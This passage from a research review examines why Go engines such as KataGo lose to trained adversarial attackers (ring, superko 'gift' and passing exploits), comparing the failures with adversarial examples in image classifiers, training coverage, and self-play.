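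If Wu is right, the counting rule is a predictive but fragile pattern, like those that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs. The errors look different, though both the linear account of image attacks and Wu's conjecture involve a sum that grows too large. In the image attacks, thousands of separate tiny changes add up, while in Wu's conjecture the ring makes the network count a few real liberties repeatedly.

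Two features of KataGo complicate the conjecture. First, its network receives liberty counts as an input, which should reduce the need to add them up, though it may still have to count eyes or liberties that a group could gain later. Second, the network uses global pooling, which gives each point a summary of the whole board, so not all information has to pass from neighbour to neighbour. But that summary doesn't show which stones are connected, so pooling would not necessarily prevent double counting.

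### What happens when the ring is broken

The best evidence that the ring matters comes from small edits to the board. Wang and colleagues took positions with a complete ring and broke it with as small a change as possible. They changed the colour of one stone in a position from a real game, and swapped the colours of two neighbouring stones in a simpler position they had constructed.

Neither edit changed the best next moves, which groups were alive, or how many liberties any stone had. The score changed by at most one point. Yet many versions of KataGo's network evaluated the complete and broken rings very differently.

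In a similar comparison, Wu kept the attacker's inner group surrounded but arranged the surrounding stones so that they did not form a closed ring, and the misjudgment disappeared. For a given arrangement, it made no difference whether most of the liberties lay outside the surrounding stones or were shared with the inner group. One objection to his conjecture is that KataGo can solve other life-and-death problems with liberties inside a group. The comparison answers this objection because KataGo can succeed with similar liberties when the large ring that causes it to fail is absent.

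These edits come close to a controlled experiment. They show that the closed ring causes the misjudgment, but not that the network counts liberties twice, because a network that treated a closed outline as a sign of safety would also change its evaluation when the ring broke. A more specific test would be to add liberties one at a time. If the network counts each liberty twice, an extra liberty should raise its estimate of safety more for a closed ring than for a broken one.

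Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo's activations, the numbers its network computes at each layer, for complete and broken rings. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. At layer 26, two or three channels differed across the whole board, while earlier layers had no comparable difference. The same channels stood out in both the real position and the constructed one.

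Two further comparisons connect these channels to the ring. When Wang and colleagues made a similar edit to a ring that was already broken, the channels no longer stood out. They also gave the same ring to a later version of KataGo that had trained on such positions, and its activations differed from the original network's in the same channels. The differences between versions trained on rings and those that weren't became pronounced around layer 21, so the mistake may begin before layer 26.

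The depth fits Wu's conjecture, since a count needs many layers to travel round a large ring. But most judgments about the whole board probably form late in the network. The channels might also carry the result of the mistake, such as a wrong estimate of who is winning, without helping to cause it. The differences were fainter when the ring was safe anyway, which is some evidence for this. To find out, researchers could change these channels directly and see whether KataGo's judgment of the ring improves.

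The concentration of differences in a few channels is also weak evidence against superposition as the explanation for the cyclic attack. Interference among many loosely related features would probably produce smaller differences spread over many channels. The evidence is weak because a channel need not correspond to a single feature, and many small effects earlier in the network could still feed into the same few channels.

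### Is convolution to blame?

If the engines fail because convolution passes information only between neighbouring points, larger neighbourhoods might help. In a test by the team that developed the attack, networks whose convolutions covered a larger area handled rings no better. The test was confounded because these networks learned from old KataGo games, which contained few large rings and were played by networks with the same weakness. A network with larger neighbourhoods could also learn the same counting rule and move the counts in longer steps.

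Tseng and colleagues ran a cleaner test by replacing convolution with a vision transformer, in which each point on the board can use information from every other point in a single layer. Their engine had 16 layers and trained for 563 V100 GPU-days, only on games it played against itself, so it could not have learned the mistake from KataGo's games.

The resulting player was very strong, though weaker than KataGo with the same amount of computation. *Vision transformer* estimates its rating at 3,877 with 32,768 visits, comparable to the best professionals. With 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals. It lost the other after misplaying a complicated opening pattern that earlier Go engines had also misplayed. KataGo's developers had fixed this weakness with hand-made training positions, which Tseng and colleagues did not use.

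Tseng and colleagues then continued training the original attacker against the new engine. It won 78% of games when the engine used 65,536 visits. In one game, the attacker claimed the centre on move 17 and had its inner group in place by move 49. The engine completed a ring around this group on move 248 and captured the inner stones on move 255. The attacker then played back into the empty space and built a new inner group. By move 283 the ring could no longer be saved, and the attacker captured it on move 335.

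The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 × 11. The attack on KataGo succeeded only on boards of at least 12 × 12, where the attacker had room to set up the ring. A transformer can connect any two points on a small board directly, so distance is unlikely to be the whole problem.

These results refute the claim that the weakness requires convolution. They do not refute Wu's explanation that the networks learn a counting rule, because a transformer could also learn to pass counts from stone to stone. Training would favor this rule in any network because it is simple and nearly always right. Before anyone ran the test, Wu had said he did not know whether a transformer would do better.

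Tseng and colleagues conclude that the shared weakness comes either from how these engines are trained or from deep learning in general. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or some other design would avoid it. The engine's trouble with the opening pattern also suggests that similar training can produce similar weaknesses in different network types.

### A mixture of the two designs

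Convolution may still make rings harder to learn, even if the failure can occur without it. The best evidence comes from ResTNet, a network that combines convolutional and transformer blocks. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues compared a version with seven convolutional and three transformer blocks to a network with ten convolutional blocks. Both learned from one million games between strong human players.

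The test used 24 openings from games between the original attacker and KataGo, each with a ring already on the board. The attacker played every opening 30 times against each network. It succeeded in 70.4% of games against the convolutional network and 23.9% of games against the mixed one.

The mixed network also predicted more accurately who would own each point at the end of the game. In this prediction, 1 means Black, −1 means White and 0 means complete uncertainty. The convolutional network was often confidently wrong about the rings, and its average squared error on the ring positions was 2.58. The mixed network's error was 1.07, which is a large improvement but about the same as the error of 1 that a network would get by predicting 0 everywhere.

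Ju and colleagues found a similar benefit for ladders, long zigzag chases whose outcome can depend on a stone on the far side of the board. After extra training to predict whether the fleeing stones would escape, the mixed network was right 80.0% of the time, compared with 59.2% for the convolutional one. Convolution therefore seems to make it harder to combine information from distant parts of the board, and rings are one example of this difficulty.

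However, Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the mixed network. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also lost only 2.5% of games to the original attacker, at 512 visits, but became easy to beat once the attacker had trained against it. The mixed network might have the same weakness.

The purely convolutional network in this study never learned from self-play, yet it lost to most of the attacks, so self-play doesn't seem to be necessary for misjudging rings either. Some of these losses may reflect general weakness, because the network was much smaller than KataGo's and had to start from difficult positions. But its large errors about who owned the stones suggest that it did misjudge the rings. Like KataGo and the transformer, it was trained on games that probably contained very few large rings.

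KataGo began offering transformer networks in the summer of 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports that they make fewer mistakes in complicated fights with the same amount of search. Nobody appears to have published a test of these networks against cyclic attacks. Even if they resisted the attacks, the transformer design might not be the reason, because KataGo's developers have included ring positions in its training since December 2022. To isolate the effect of the design, researchers would have to train a convolutional network and a transformer on the same games, then train a new attacker against each.

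## Do Go engines react too much to small changes, or too little?

While the attacker surrounds KataGo's ring of stones, KataGo still predicts that it will almost certainly win. GoogLeNet made the opposite mistake when added noise changed its classification of an image that still showed a panda. If every Go exploit relied on the engine reacting too little and every image attack on the classifier reacting too much, the two would be unlikely to share a cause.

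Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define both mistakes by comparing a classifier f with an oracle O that always gives the right answer. An attacker turns an input x, which the classifier gets right, into a nearby input x*. The classifier can then go wrong in two ways:

- Over-sensitivity: f(x*) ≠ f(x), although O(x*) = O(x)
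- Over-invariance: f(x*) = f(x), although O(x*) ≠ O(x)

In Go, f can be the engine's estimate or its choice of move, and the oracle is perfect play.

### Giving away two stones

The gift attack, a superko exploit, is the clearest case of a Go engine reacting too little to a change (over-invariance). Tseng and colleagues trained the attacker against KataGo's strongest network of December 2023, using 6% of the computation used to train that network. The attacker won 91% of games against KataGo with 512 visits, well above the 64 at which they consider KataGo superhuman.

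The attack needs a spot where KataGo has a single stone next to an attacking group that should die. It then runs as follows:

1. KataGo adds a second stone beside the first, although the attacker can capture both.
2. The attacker captures the two stones by playing one.
3. KataGo would normally capture that one stone in return. But this would leave a single KataGo stone in the spot, exactly as before step 1, so superko forbids it.
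4. The attacker uses the extra turn to complete a second eye, and its dead group comes back to life.

*Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's site, follows one game. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances reaches 98% by move 24. KataGo first offers two stones at move 206 and repeats the offer several times, which does no harm at first. At move 263 the attacker makes an eye at the top of the board, and from then on another offer there would revive the attacker's whole group. KataGo makes that offer at move 344, and the attacker has its second eye by move 347. KataGo still seems to be ahead until it makes the same mistake on the left side at move 366, and it loses by 10.5 points.

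A human would avoid all this by not adding the second stone. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, used the attack to beat KataGo at one visit. He had to leave KataGo no threats, because a threat and its answer change the board elsewhere and make the recapture legal. Several human attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo never offered the stones for capture, even though the positions were ready.

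KataGo's network has the information it needs to detect the danger. It was trained with superko, and its inputs include the rules in force and the moves that superko currently forbids. A milder version of superko forbids repeating a board only when the same player is to move, which would allow KataGo's recapture, so the network's evaluation of these positions should depend on which version applies. David Wu examined the network's raw outputs there and found that its predictions did not vary when he changed the superko rule.

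Wu's best guess is that the network generalises too far. He estimates that in more than 99.9% of positions, the version of superko affects neither the best move nor the likely result. The shape used in the attack also turns up fairly often in ordinary games, where the moves came in a different order and the gift is harmless. Ignoring the rule therefore barely hurts the network's performance in training. This failure resembles a classifier's reliance on fragile patterns in photographs, but here the network fails by not responding to a change.

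Over-invariance explains why KataGo evaluates the gift as harmless, but not why it plays a move that gains nothing even without superko. One likely reason is that the scoring rules don't penalize captured stones, so a harmless gift doesn't lower KataGo's score. The research team suspects that KataGo makes the gift only when it rates no other move much higher. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, which is why, according to Wu, search corrects it more easily than a mistake about a ring.

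### Passing too soon

Wang and colleagues' earliest attacker relied on the scoring rules. It took one corner and left stray stones in the areas KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, and the game ended with the attacker ahead on points. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search.

Human players would agree that the stray stones are dead and remove them before counting, and KataGo would win. Under Tromp's rules the stones stay on the board, and one stray white stone in an empty black area of 100 points can make Black lose all 100, because Black no longer encloses the area alone. The experiments used a version of the rules that removed stray stones automatically, but only from territory so secure that its owner could pass for the rest of the game without losing it. KataGo needed to capture the other stray stones before passing, but it passed without doing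 so.

Some observers suggested that KataGo was following human custom. Wang and colleagues reject this because they had switched off the options that make KataGo pass in a more human way. The rule set they used was at least as common in KataGo's training as any other, although Wu estimated that it made up between a few percent and 20% of the data.

The failure looks like over-invariance, because KataGo passes even though a stray stone changes the score enormously. It may have learned to treat passing as safe once a game is clearly won, without checking whether stray stones still count. To test this, researchers could remove the stray stones one at a time, or change the scoring rules, and see whether KataGo becomes more or less likely to pass.

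The weakness was also easy to find. A hand-written program that played random moves near the edge won almost half its games as White against the unprotected KataGo. With a small amount of search (8 visits), KataGo lost only 15% of games to the usual version of the trained attacker, but it lost 88% to a version that simulated KataGo's search as well as its network.

The passing rule that Wang and colleagues added lets KataGo pass only when its remaining legal moves all lie inside its own completely secure territory. With this rule, KataGo beat the attacker in all 1,000 test games. It also played about as well as before, winning 456 of 1,000 games against the unprotected version when neither used search. They did not retrain the network, so it presumably still misjudged these positions. Such a short rule works because the whole attack depends on KataGo passing, whereas an attack that adds noise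 to a photograph doesn't depend on any single action that a rule could forbid.

### When every counter matters

In some games, such as Nim, almost any small change can reverse the right answer. Two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Nim is an impartial game, meaning both players always have the same moves available.

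You can tell who is winning by writing the heap sizes in binary, one above the other, and counting the 1s in each column. The player to move is losing if every column has an even number of 1s, and winning otherwise. Heaps of 1, 2 and 3 are 01, 10 and 11, so both columns have two 1s and the player to move is losing. If that player takes one counter from the largest heap, the right column has only one 1, and the next player wins by removing the heap of 1, which leaves two equal heaps.

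Parity, whether a count is odd or even, depends on every part of the input. So if one heap in Nim is hidden, the others may give no clue about who is winning. But in Go, part of the board usually gives some information about the whole.

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained agents to play Nim using the method of AlphaZero, the self-play program on which KataGo's training is modelled. The journal *Machine Learning* has since published the work, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Søren Riis and Bei Zhou show AI's game-playing still has flaws* (2026). The five-heap game started with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters. The six-heap game added a heap of 11, and the seven-heap game added another of 13. The network's value estimate was correct about the winner in 90% of positions with five heaps and just over 60% with six. With seven heaps it was little better than chance,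 although that game has only 645,120 possible positions.

Search did not always help. In one five-heap position, the network gave 97.4% probability to taking eight counters from the last heap, but the only winning move was to take seven. The search never settled on the winning move. Judging by the figures, it tried that move once in its first 65,536 simulations and about nine times in 4.2 million.

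Two control experiments support the view that parity is the difficulty, but neither is decisive. In the first, Zhou and Riis replaced the network with tables that had a separate entry for every position. On five heaps, the tables chose the best move about twice as often as the network did, but were no better at predicting the winner. In the second, each player owned some of the heaps and could take counters only from those. An agent learned this game within ten rounds of training, but the best strategy is always to take one counter, so the game is also easier in other ways.

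Mistakes in self-play may add to the problem. Training labels each position by who went on to win, and a blunder can make that label wrong. In *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels*, Zhou and Riis (2023) found that a network failed to learn the parity of 100-bit strings when more than 5% of the labels were wrong.

But the problem remains even when every label is correct. Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, trained networks on a million correctly labelled examples with 20 heaps. A network that received only the current position chose a winning move about 8% of the time. One that also received the position before the opponent's last move eventually reached 99.998%. The earlier position always had balanced columns, so the network only had to find the heap that changed and undo its effect. Partway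 through training, when this network was right 54% of the time, it took exactly one counter too many or too few in all but two of its 46,206 mistakes.

Riis also proves that a simplified class of shallow networks cannot compute parity for inputs of every size. The proof doesn't cover the networks in the experiments, which have fewer restrictions, so it can't explain their failure by itself.

Nim shows that networks can struggle when a tiny change should reverse their answer. Go has similar situations, such as capturing races decided by a single liberty. But the Nim agents fail in ordinary positions without any attacker, and the seven-heap network's estimates stay near zero, favoring neither player, whereas KataGo predicts the wrong winner with near certainty.

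### Classifiers can react too little as well

Image classifiers can be over-invariant too. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, 2018) built one that can also run backwards, turning its final numbers into a picture. For ImageNet, 1,000 of these numbers are class scores, and the rest play no part in the decision. They combined the class scores from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same 1,000 class scores as the first. They found nearly the same effect in ResNet152, an ordinary classifier.

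Their explanation is close to Wu's account of the gift attack. Training rewards a classifier for finding enough evidence to predict the label, but not for using the remaining evidence.

Those pictures differ completely from the photograph whose scores they share, whereas Tramèr and colleagues kept the changes small. They turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by altering 20 pixels, and classifiers trained to resist small changes still read it as a 3. They also tested a classifier that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1). On digits they had redrawn by hand within that limit, the classifier agreed with people only 12% of the time, because the guarantee held even though the right answer had changed.

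Defences against small perturbations can make this worse. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019), classifiers trained to resist such perturbations were more vulnerable to over-invariance than undefended ones. The budget ε limits only the size of a change, so a classifier that learns to ignore every change within a large budget will also ignore some that change the correct label. So far this has mainly been a problem for handwritten digits, because the budgets used for photographs are too small to turn one object into another.

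The resemblance to Go calls for caution because some over-invariance in classifiers is a side effect of defending them against noise, and nobody had trained KataGo to ignore small changes to the board.

### The answer depends on the comparison

Jacobsen and colleagues point out that the same mistake can count as over-sensitivity or over-invariance, depending on the input it is compared with. If a network labels a picture of a cat as a dog, it is over-sensitive compared with a cat picture it labels correctly, and over-invariant compared with a picture of a dog. The distinction is informative only when the two inputs are close together.

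The cyclic attack shows both kinds of error, even between similar positions. KataGo is over-sensitive when one stone breaks the ring and its evaluation changes, although the right moves do not. It is over-invariant when the ring loses its last chance of escape and the estimate barely changes. In one game that Wang and colleagues describe, KataGo's estimate also jumped up and down between moves 248 and 272.

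| Failure | What changes | Right answer | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy panda | Faint noise | Same | Changes |
| Redrawn digit | 20 pixels | Changes | Same |
| Pointless stones added to a Go position | One or two stones | Same | Changes |
| Broken ring | One stone | Same | Changes |
| Ring that can no longer escape | One move | Changes | Nearly the same |
| Gift attack | The superko rule | Changes | Same |

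Image classifiers and Go engines both react too much to some changes and too little to others, so the direction of the error separates individual exploits better than it separates games from images. It also affects which remedies could work. The penalty that protected the Pong agent from noise makes a network less sensitive, so a version of it might help KataGo ignore pointless stones. But it would not teach KataGo when superko matters and, judging by the experiments with digits, it could make mistakes like the gift more common.

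## Is the cause too few training examples?

KataGo's worst mistakes involve rings and superko and occur in positions that seldom come up in its training games, so it may just need more examples of those positions. This coverage explanation is right only if the dangerous positions were rare in training and what KataGo learned from other positions did not carry over to them.

Rarity alone can't be the cause. After the opening, almost every position in a game of Go is new to KataGo, yet it plays most of them at a superhuman level because it generalises from similar ones. If the problem is only that KataGo trained on too few rings, adding a modest number to its training data should teach it about rings in general. If it generalises poorly, the extra examples will protect it only against rings much like the ones it trained on.

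### How rare are dangerous rings?

David Wu estimates that large rings that aren't already safe for some other reason arise in fewer than 0.1% of games. He says a notable case comes up in professional tournaments and leagues only every few years and usually makes the Go news. Go programmers had known since 2020 or 2021 that engines misjudge rings, but Wu explains in *Ars Technica article about go* that there were too few natural examples to train on. The attack on KataGo made examples much easier to generate.

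Training puts little pressure on a network to correct such a rare mistake. Suppose that dangerous rings appear in one training position out of 10,000, and that the network gives the eventual winner only a 1% chance in all of them. The usual penalty for such a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the winner, which here is −ln(0.01), or about 4.6. Averaged over all positions, the mistakes about rings add

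4.6 / 10,000 ≈ 0.0005

to the loss. The network could save about as much by raising the probability it gives to winners in ordinary positions from 90% to 90.04%.

### Why ordinary groups teach the wrong lesson

KataGo's training includes plenty of practice at judging whether large groups will live. Wu thinks this practice causes the error, because it rewards a way of counting that fails only on rings. In the Go forum discussion *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, RobertJasiek asked how Wu could know that the network had generalised at all, let alone wrongly, when nobody had reverse-engineered it.

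Wu agreed that his explanation was unproven, but said that in the many positions he edited, the large errors appeared when a group closed into a ring.

He also had evidence from small networks he had trained years earlier, with too few layers for information to cross the board. They predicted that stones close to the group's eyes would live, but their predictions were less confident for stones farther along the same chain. Connected stones always live or die together, so a network that had learned this would make the same prediction for all of them. The small networks evidently based their prediction for each stone on whatever information had reached it along the chain. KataGo is much deeper, so this is only indirect evidence of how it evaluates a ring.

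The number of rings in training can't be the whole explanation either. Ju and colleagues' mixed network judged rings better than a convolutional network trained on the same games, so a network's design also affects what it learns from a few examples.

### Adding rings to KataGo's training

Starting in December 2022, KataGo's developers had 0.08% of its self-play games begin from hand-written positions with a ring attack already under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as players found other configurations. After two months, Wu reported that the network's predictions had shifted dramatically for many of these positions and were still improving with each new network.

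Wu took the rapid early change as further evidence that dangerous rings had been much rarer than a few tenths of a percent. The inference is reasonable because so few extra games would hardly have mattered if self-play had already produced as many.

Most of the early improvement was in positions only a few moves before the capture. Wu expected the learning to "propagate backward" from there. In those positions, the search can reach the capture and correct the network's evaluation. Once the network evaluates them correctly, a search that starts a few moves earlier can reach them and correct the evaluation of the earlier position too. Until this process reaches the start of the attack, an attacker can still win by making the capture inevitable well in advance.

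By May 2023, the training had stopped the original attack. Wang and colleagues' attacker lost all 50 games against a KataGo network that used only 32 visits. They then continued training the attacker against the defended networks. After 1,155 more days of V100 computation, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000 visits, though the last figure comes from only 40 games. It still captured rings, but in a slightly different way. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the project's site, contrasts this with the passing exploit, which was much easier to fix.

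Tseng and colleagues repeated the test on later networks, and the table shows their results. The last column gives the total computation used to train the attacker, including its earlier versions, as a percentage of the total used to train the victim. The original attacker's figure is 10%, lower than the 14% Wang and colleagues gave, because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate for KataGo's training.

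| KataGo network | Attacker | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins with more visits | Attacker's share of computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no ring training | Original | 97% | 72% (10 million visits) | 10% |
| May 2023, 5 months of ring training | Original, fine-tuned | 47% | 17.5% (100,000 visits) | 13% |
| December 2023, 1 year of ring training | May 2023 attacker, fine-tuned | 65% | 27% (65,536 visits) | 13% |
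| May 2024, 1.4 years of ring training | May 2023 attacker, fine-tuned separately | 75% | 56% (65,536 visits) | 9% |

The attacker that beat the May 2024 network builds larger, more oblong rings than the original attacker did. In February 2024, Wu had also added positions from the previous ring attack and the gift attack to that network's training. Yet fine-tuning the attacker took only about 290 V100 days, a quarter of what the May 2023 attacker had needed.

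The rows aren't perfectly comparable, because the attackers trained for different lengths of time and the two later networks have a newer design. Still, there is no sign of a clear decline in the attackers' success after more than a year of extra ring training. There should have been one if a modest number of examples were enough to teach the general idea.

A few tenths of a percent is still a small amount. Wang and colleagues found that reaching a given win rate took more computation against the defended network than against the undefended one. They thought it plausible that with much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo would take too much computation to be practical.

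### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues fine-tuned the undefended June 2022 network with 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. That 18% is 225 times the share of ring games that KataGo's developers started with. When the network's win rate stopped improving, they fine-tuned the attacker against the new network until the attacker won most of its games or used up its budget. They repeated this cycle for nine rounds.

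At 256 visits, each new network quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the attacker it had trained on. It rarely reached 100%, even though the attacker played terribly by ordinary standards. The ninth attacker then won 59% of games against the final network at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536 visits, having used 26% as much computation as that network.

Forgetting does not explain this result. If KataGo had lost the ability to avoid one kind of ring while it learned about the next, the first kind would have worked against it again. But with enough search, the networks still beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds, and their training data still included games from those rounds. They kept what they had learned and were still vulnerable to the next variation.

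The variations look minor to a person. The attackers differ in the size and position of the ring, and most of all in the stones they place inside it. The ninth attacker tends to use a very small inner group. Tseng and colleagues report that humans find these attacks about equally easy to defend against.

A network might also do well against a sequence of related attackers and badly against one with a different history. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new attacker that was not used in the nine rounds. They started from an early version of the original attacker that did not yet rely on rings. The new attacker still came to use rings, this time long ones among many stones that could be captured on the next move. With 5% of the final network's computation, it won 81% of games at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits, it won 4%, according to *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the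 project's site.

Another new attacker, fine-tuned from the finished original, won 91% of games at 512 visits but also failed when the network searched much more. The nine rounds therefore gave real protection, since the undefended network had nearly always lost at 4,096 visits. But only the ninth attacker, which had learned from all the previous rounds, showed how weak the network still was at high visit counts. Testing with only the two new attackers would have made the defence look much stronger than it was.

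The training also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The June 2022 network won 66% of games against the final one when both used 4,096 visits. Learning to handle rings shouldn't require that loss, because playing well against an attacker and playing well in general are the same goal in Go. The loss more likely comes from the training method, which replaced some ordinary self-play with games against a very odd opponent.

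### Many kinds of ring

Wu attributes the repeated failures to the enormous variety of fights over rings. The ring may have a large eye, a small eye or none. The group inside it may be dead, alive or undecided. The ring's owner may be racing to capture stones outside it, trying to make eyes for it, or both. The ring may be solidly or loosely connected, contain another ring, or depend on a repeating capture that superko restricts.

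Even if these features varied independently and the last three had only two values each, there would be 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 216 combinations, before counting the size of the ring or the liberties of each group. An attacker only has to find one combination that KataGo misjudges, and after that nothing rewards it for finding others. Training on that attacker's games therefore teaches KataGo about only a small part of the range.

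Ordinary capturing races are just as varied, and even professionals who have studied them all their lives find many hard. But ordinary races come up all the time in self-play, so KataGo explores them reasonably well. According to Wu, too little of what it learns there carries over to rings. His account depends on both claims in the coverage explanation.

The number of combinations doesn't explain why people find the problem so easy. In the ring attacks that Tseng and colleagues illustrate, KataGo could save itself by capturing the inner group before the attacker captures the ring. An amateur can apply this idea to a kind of ring they have never practised on. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the engines fail to represent rings as a general feature, even after training on many examples where a ring decides the game.

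A participant in *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo With One*, a discussion on the Online Go Server's forum, was more hopeful when ring training began, because every attack so far had fallen into a clear category, such as passing, groups with few liberties, or rings. An engine might therefore learn to handle one category after another until no obvious weakness was left. Its network would only have to judge rings correctly often enough for search to correct its mistakes.

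Later results give this view some support. Search protected the final network from both new attackers. But the gift attack soon added another category, and attackers could still exploit rings after 1.4 years of KataGo's own training and after nine rounds of Tseng and colleagues' method. There may be few categories, but learning even one has proved much harder than was assumed in the argument.

KataGo has changed a lot since the last of these tests, in which the newest network dated from May 2024. According to KataGo's training site, transformers began to take over self-play in August 2026, and one is now the strongest network. The project has generated more than 106 million training games, including about 408,000 in one recent week. If 0.08% of that week's games had started from ring positions, that would have been only about 330 games.

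The published ratings can't show whether the new networks handle rings better, because the ratings come from games between KataGo networks, none of which plays to build a trap around a ring. A weakness that all the networks share would therefore hardly affect their ratings.

### How well does adversarial training work for images?

The same forum participant suggested that images are a harder case because training a classifier on attacks protects it against those exact noise patterns but leaves it just as vulnerable to slightly different ones. This underestimates current methods, which compute new noise for each training image using the network's current weights.

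Tests of these defences also compute new noise against the finished network. Against the best CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's compilation, the attacks succeed on only about a fifth of the photographs that the network classifies correctly without the noise, though the defences work less well on ImageNet.

This protection works against new noise of the kind and size used in training, but is much less reliable against other changes. For example, Ford and colleagues' adversarially trained network handled altered contrast worse than an ordinary network did.

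The budget shows why "small" can mean different things. CIFAR-10 networks usually train against changes of up to 8/255 in each of 3,072 colour values. If every value changes by the full amount, the total change, measured as ordinary straight-line distance, is

(8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 1.74

Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a distance of only 1, so it is the smaller change by this measure. But it is about 32 times the limit on any one value, so adversarial training never includes it, and the training objective doesn't require the network to resist it.

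A classifier withstands most new attacks of the type it was trained on, while KataGo keeps losing to new ring attacks, so adversarial training seems to generalise better for images than for Go. But this comparison depends on what counts as the same type. For images, an attack is of the trained type exactly when its perturbation is within the budget used in training. In Go, the attacker may play any legal move, and there is no accepted measure of how close one ring attack is to another.

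KataGo's results suggest that a ring around a small group and a ring around a larger one are partly separate problems for the network, although to a person they are clearly the same trick. If each kind of ring counts as its own type of attack, Go engines look more like classifiers, because both learn to resist the attacks they trained on and similar ones but remain vulnerable to attacks that differ more.

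### A different cause, or a more expensive attack?

Attacks on images also take far less computation to produce than attacks on game-playing agents. An attacker with access to a classifier's weights can use a single calculation to find which way to change every pixel. If each attack takes ten of these steps, adversarial training requires about ten extra forward and backward passes through the network for each image, so it takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. Going through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images 100 times would expose the network to five million attacks, each designed for its weights at that moment.

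A Go attacker has to learn by trial and error which of its moves, over hundreds of turns, lead to a win. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. Each attacker played many games, but in much the same style, and it stayed fixed while the defender trained against it. KataGo, the defender, therefore trained against nine successive strategies, while a classifier trains against millions of attacks that adapt to it throughout training.

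With so few attackers, even a system that could learn the general lesson might not learn it. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found a similar pattern in a neural network that works out which errors have occurred in a quantum computer. Adversarial training reduced a learned attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, and successful attacks at the network's main weak point fell by 96%. A new attacker then found another weak point elsewhere in the input.

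Gleave and colleagues' simulated runner had also lost to new attackers after retraining. The error-correcting network doesn't play against copies of itself and has no rings to misjudge, so a defence that stops one attacker and fails against the next is weak evidence about the underlying cause. Such a defence may fail simply because it was trained against too few attackers.

However, cost isn't the only limit on these defences. Schmidt and colleagues could train their classifier on as much new noise as they wanted, but it still resisted attacks far better on its training photographs than on new ones, because it had too few photographs to train on. KataGo's training coverage is also thin, but it lacks a wide range of attacks to train on, while it can generate as many ordinary games as its developers can pay for.

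A fairer comparison would give both systems a similar variety of attacks. Researchers could train a classifier on nine fixed methods of generating noise, chosen one after another as in Go, and then attack it with a tenth. They could also reduce the computation needed to generate Go attacks. Tseng and colleagues suggest latent adversarial training, which disturbs the numbers inside a network directly instead of searching for moves that would produce the same disturbance.

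If KataGo then resisted new kinds of ring as well as the best classifiers resist new noise, the computation needed to generate attacks would explain most of the difference between the two fields. If it still lost to new rings, a lack of examples would not be enough to explain the losses, and the cause would more likely be a limit on what the network can learn from examples.

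## Does learning by self-play leave weaknesses of its own?

KataGo encountered few dangerous rings in training because it generated its own training games, and neither side in those games had a reason to build one. A classifier trains on photographs it didn't produce, and its mistakes don't change which photographs it is given. If self-play itself creates gaps in training, part of the Go engines' weakness has a cause that can't apply to classifiers.

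### What the best opponent could win

In a two-player zero-sum game, let v(π₁, π₂) be the first player's average result when the players follow the policies π₁ and π₂. The second player's result is the negative of this. A best response to π₂ is a policy for the first player that makes v as large as possible. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by switching to another policy π₁′ or π₂′:

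v(π₁′, π₂) ≤ v(π₁, π₂) ≤ v(π₁, π₂′)

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define the exploitability of a pair of policies as

½ · [ max over π₁′ of v(π₁′, π₂) − min over π₂′ of v(π₁, π₂′) ]

A strategy's exploitability is what a best response earns against it on average, playing each side half of the time. It is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1. A player who chooses rock half of the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, has an exploitability of ¼, and one who chooses all three equally often has an exploitability of 0.

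Some idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium. In fictitious play, which dates from 1951, each new policy is a best response to the average of all earlier ones, and the exploitability of that average shrinks towards zero. A player that responds only to the latest policy has no such guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors, it would cycle from rock to paper to scissors forever and be fully exploitable at every step.

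Deep reinforcement learning does not meet the conditions of the proof. Fictitious play needs an exact best response at each step. Czempin and Gleave point out that training may get stuck at a local optimum, and that the network may be unable to represent the best response. Plain self-play also trains against the current policy instead of an average over all of training.

Self-play is mainly at risk of cycling through the same strategies in games with hidden information or simultaneous moves, where a good player has to be unpredictable. In Go, both players see the whole board, and a perfect player could choose the best move every time. Self-play in Go is therefore less likely to cycle, but the resulting engine can still have errors that its own games never expose.

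### An error that never comes up

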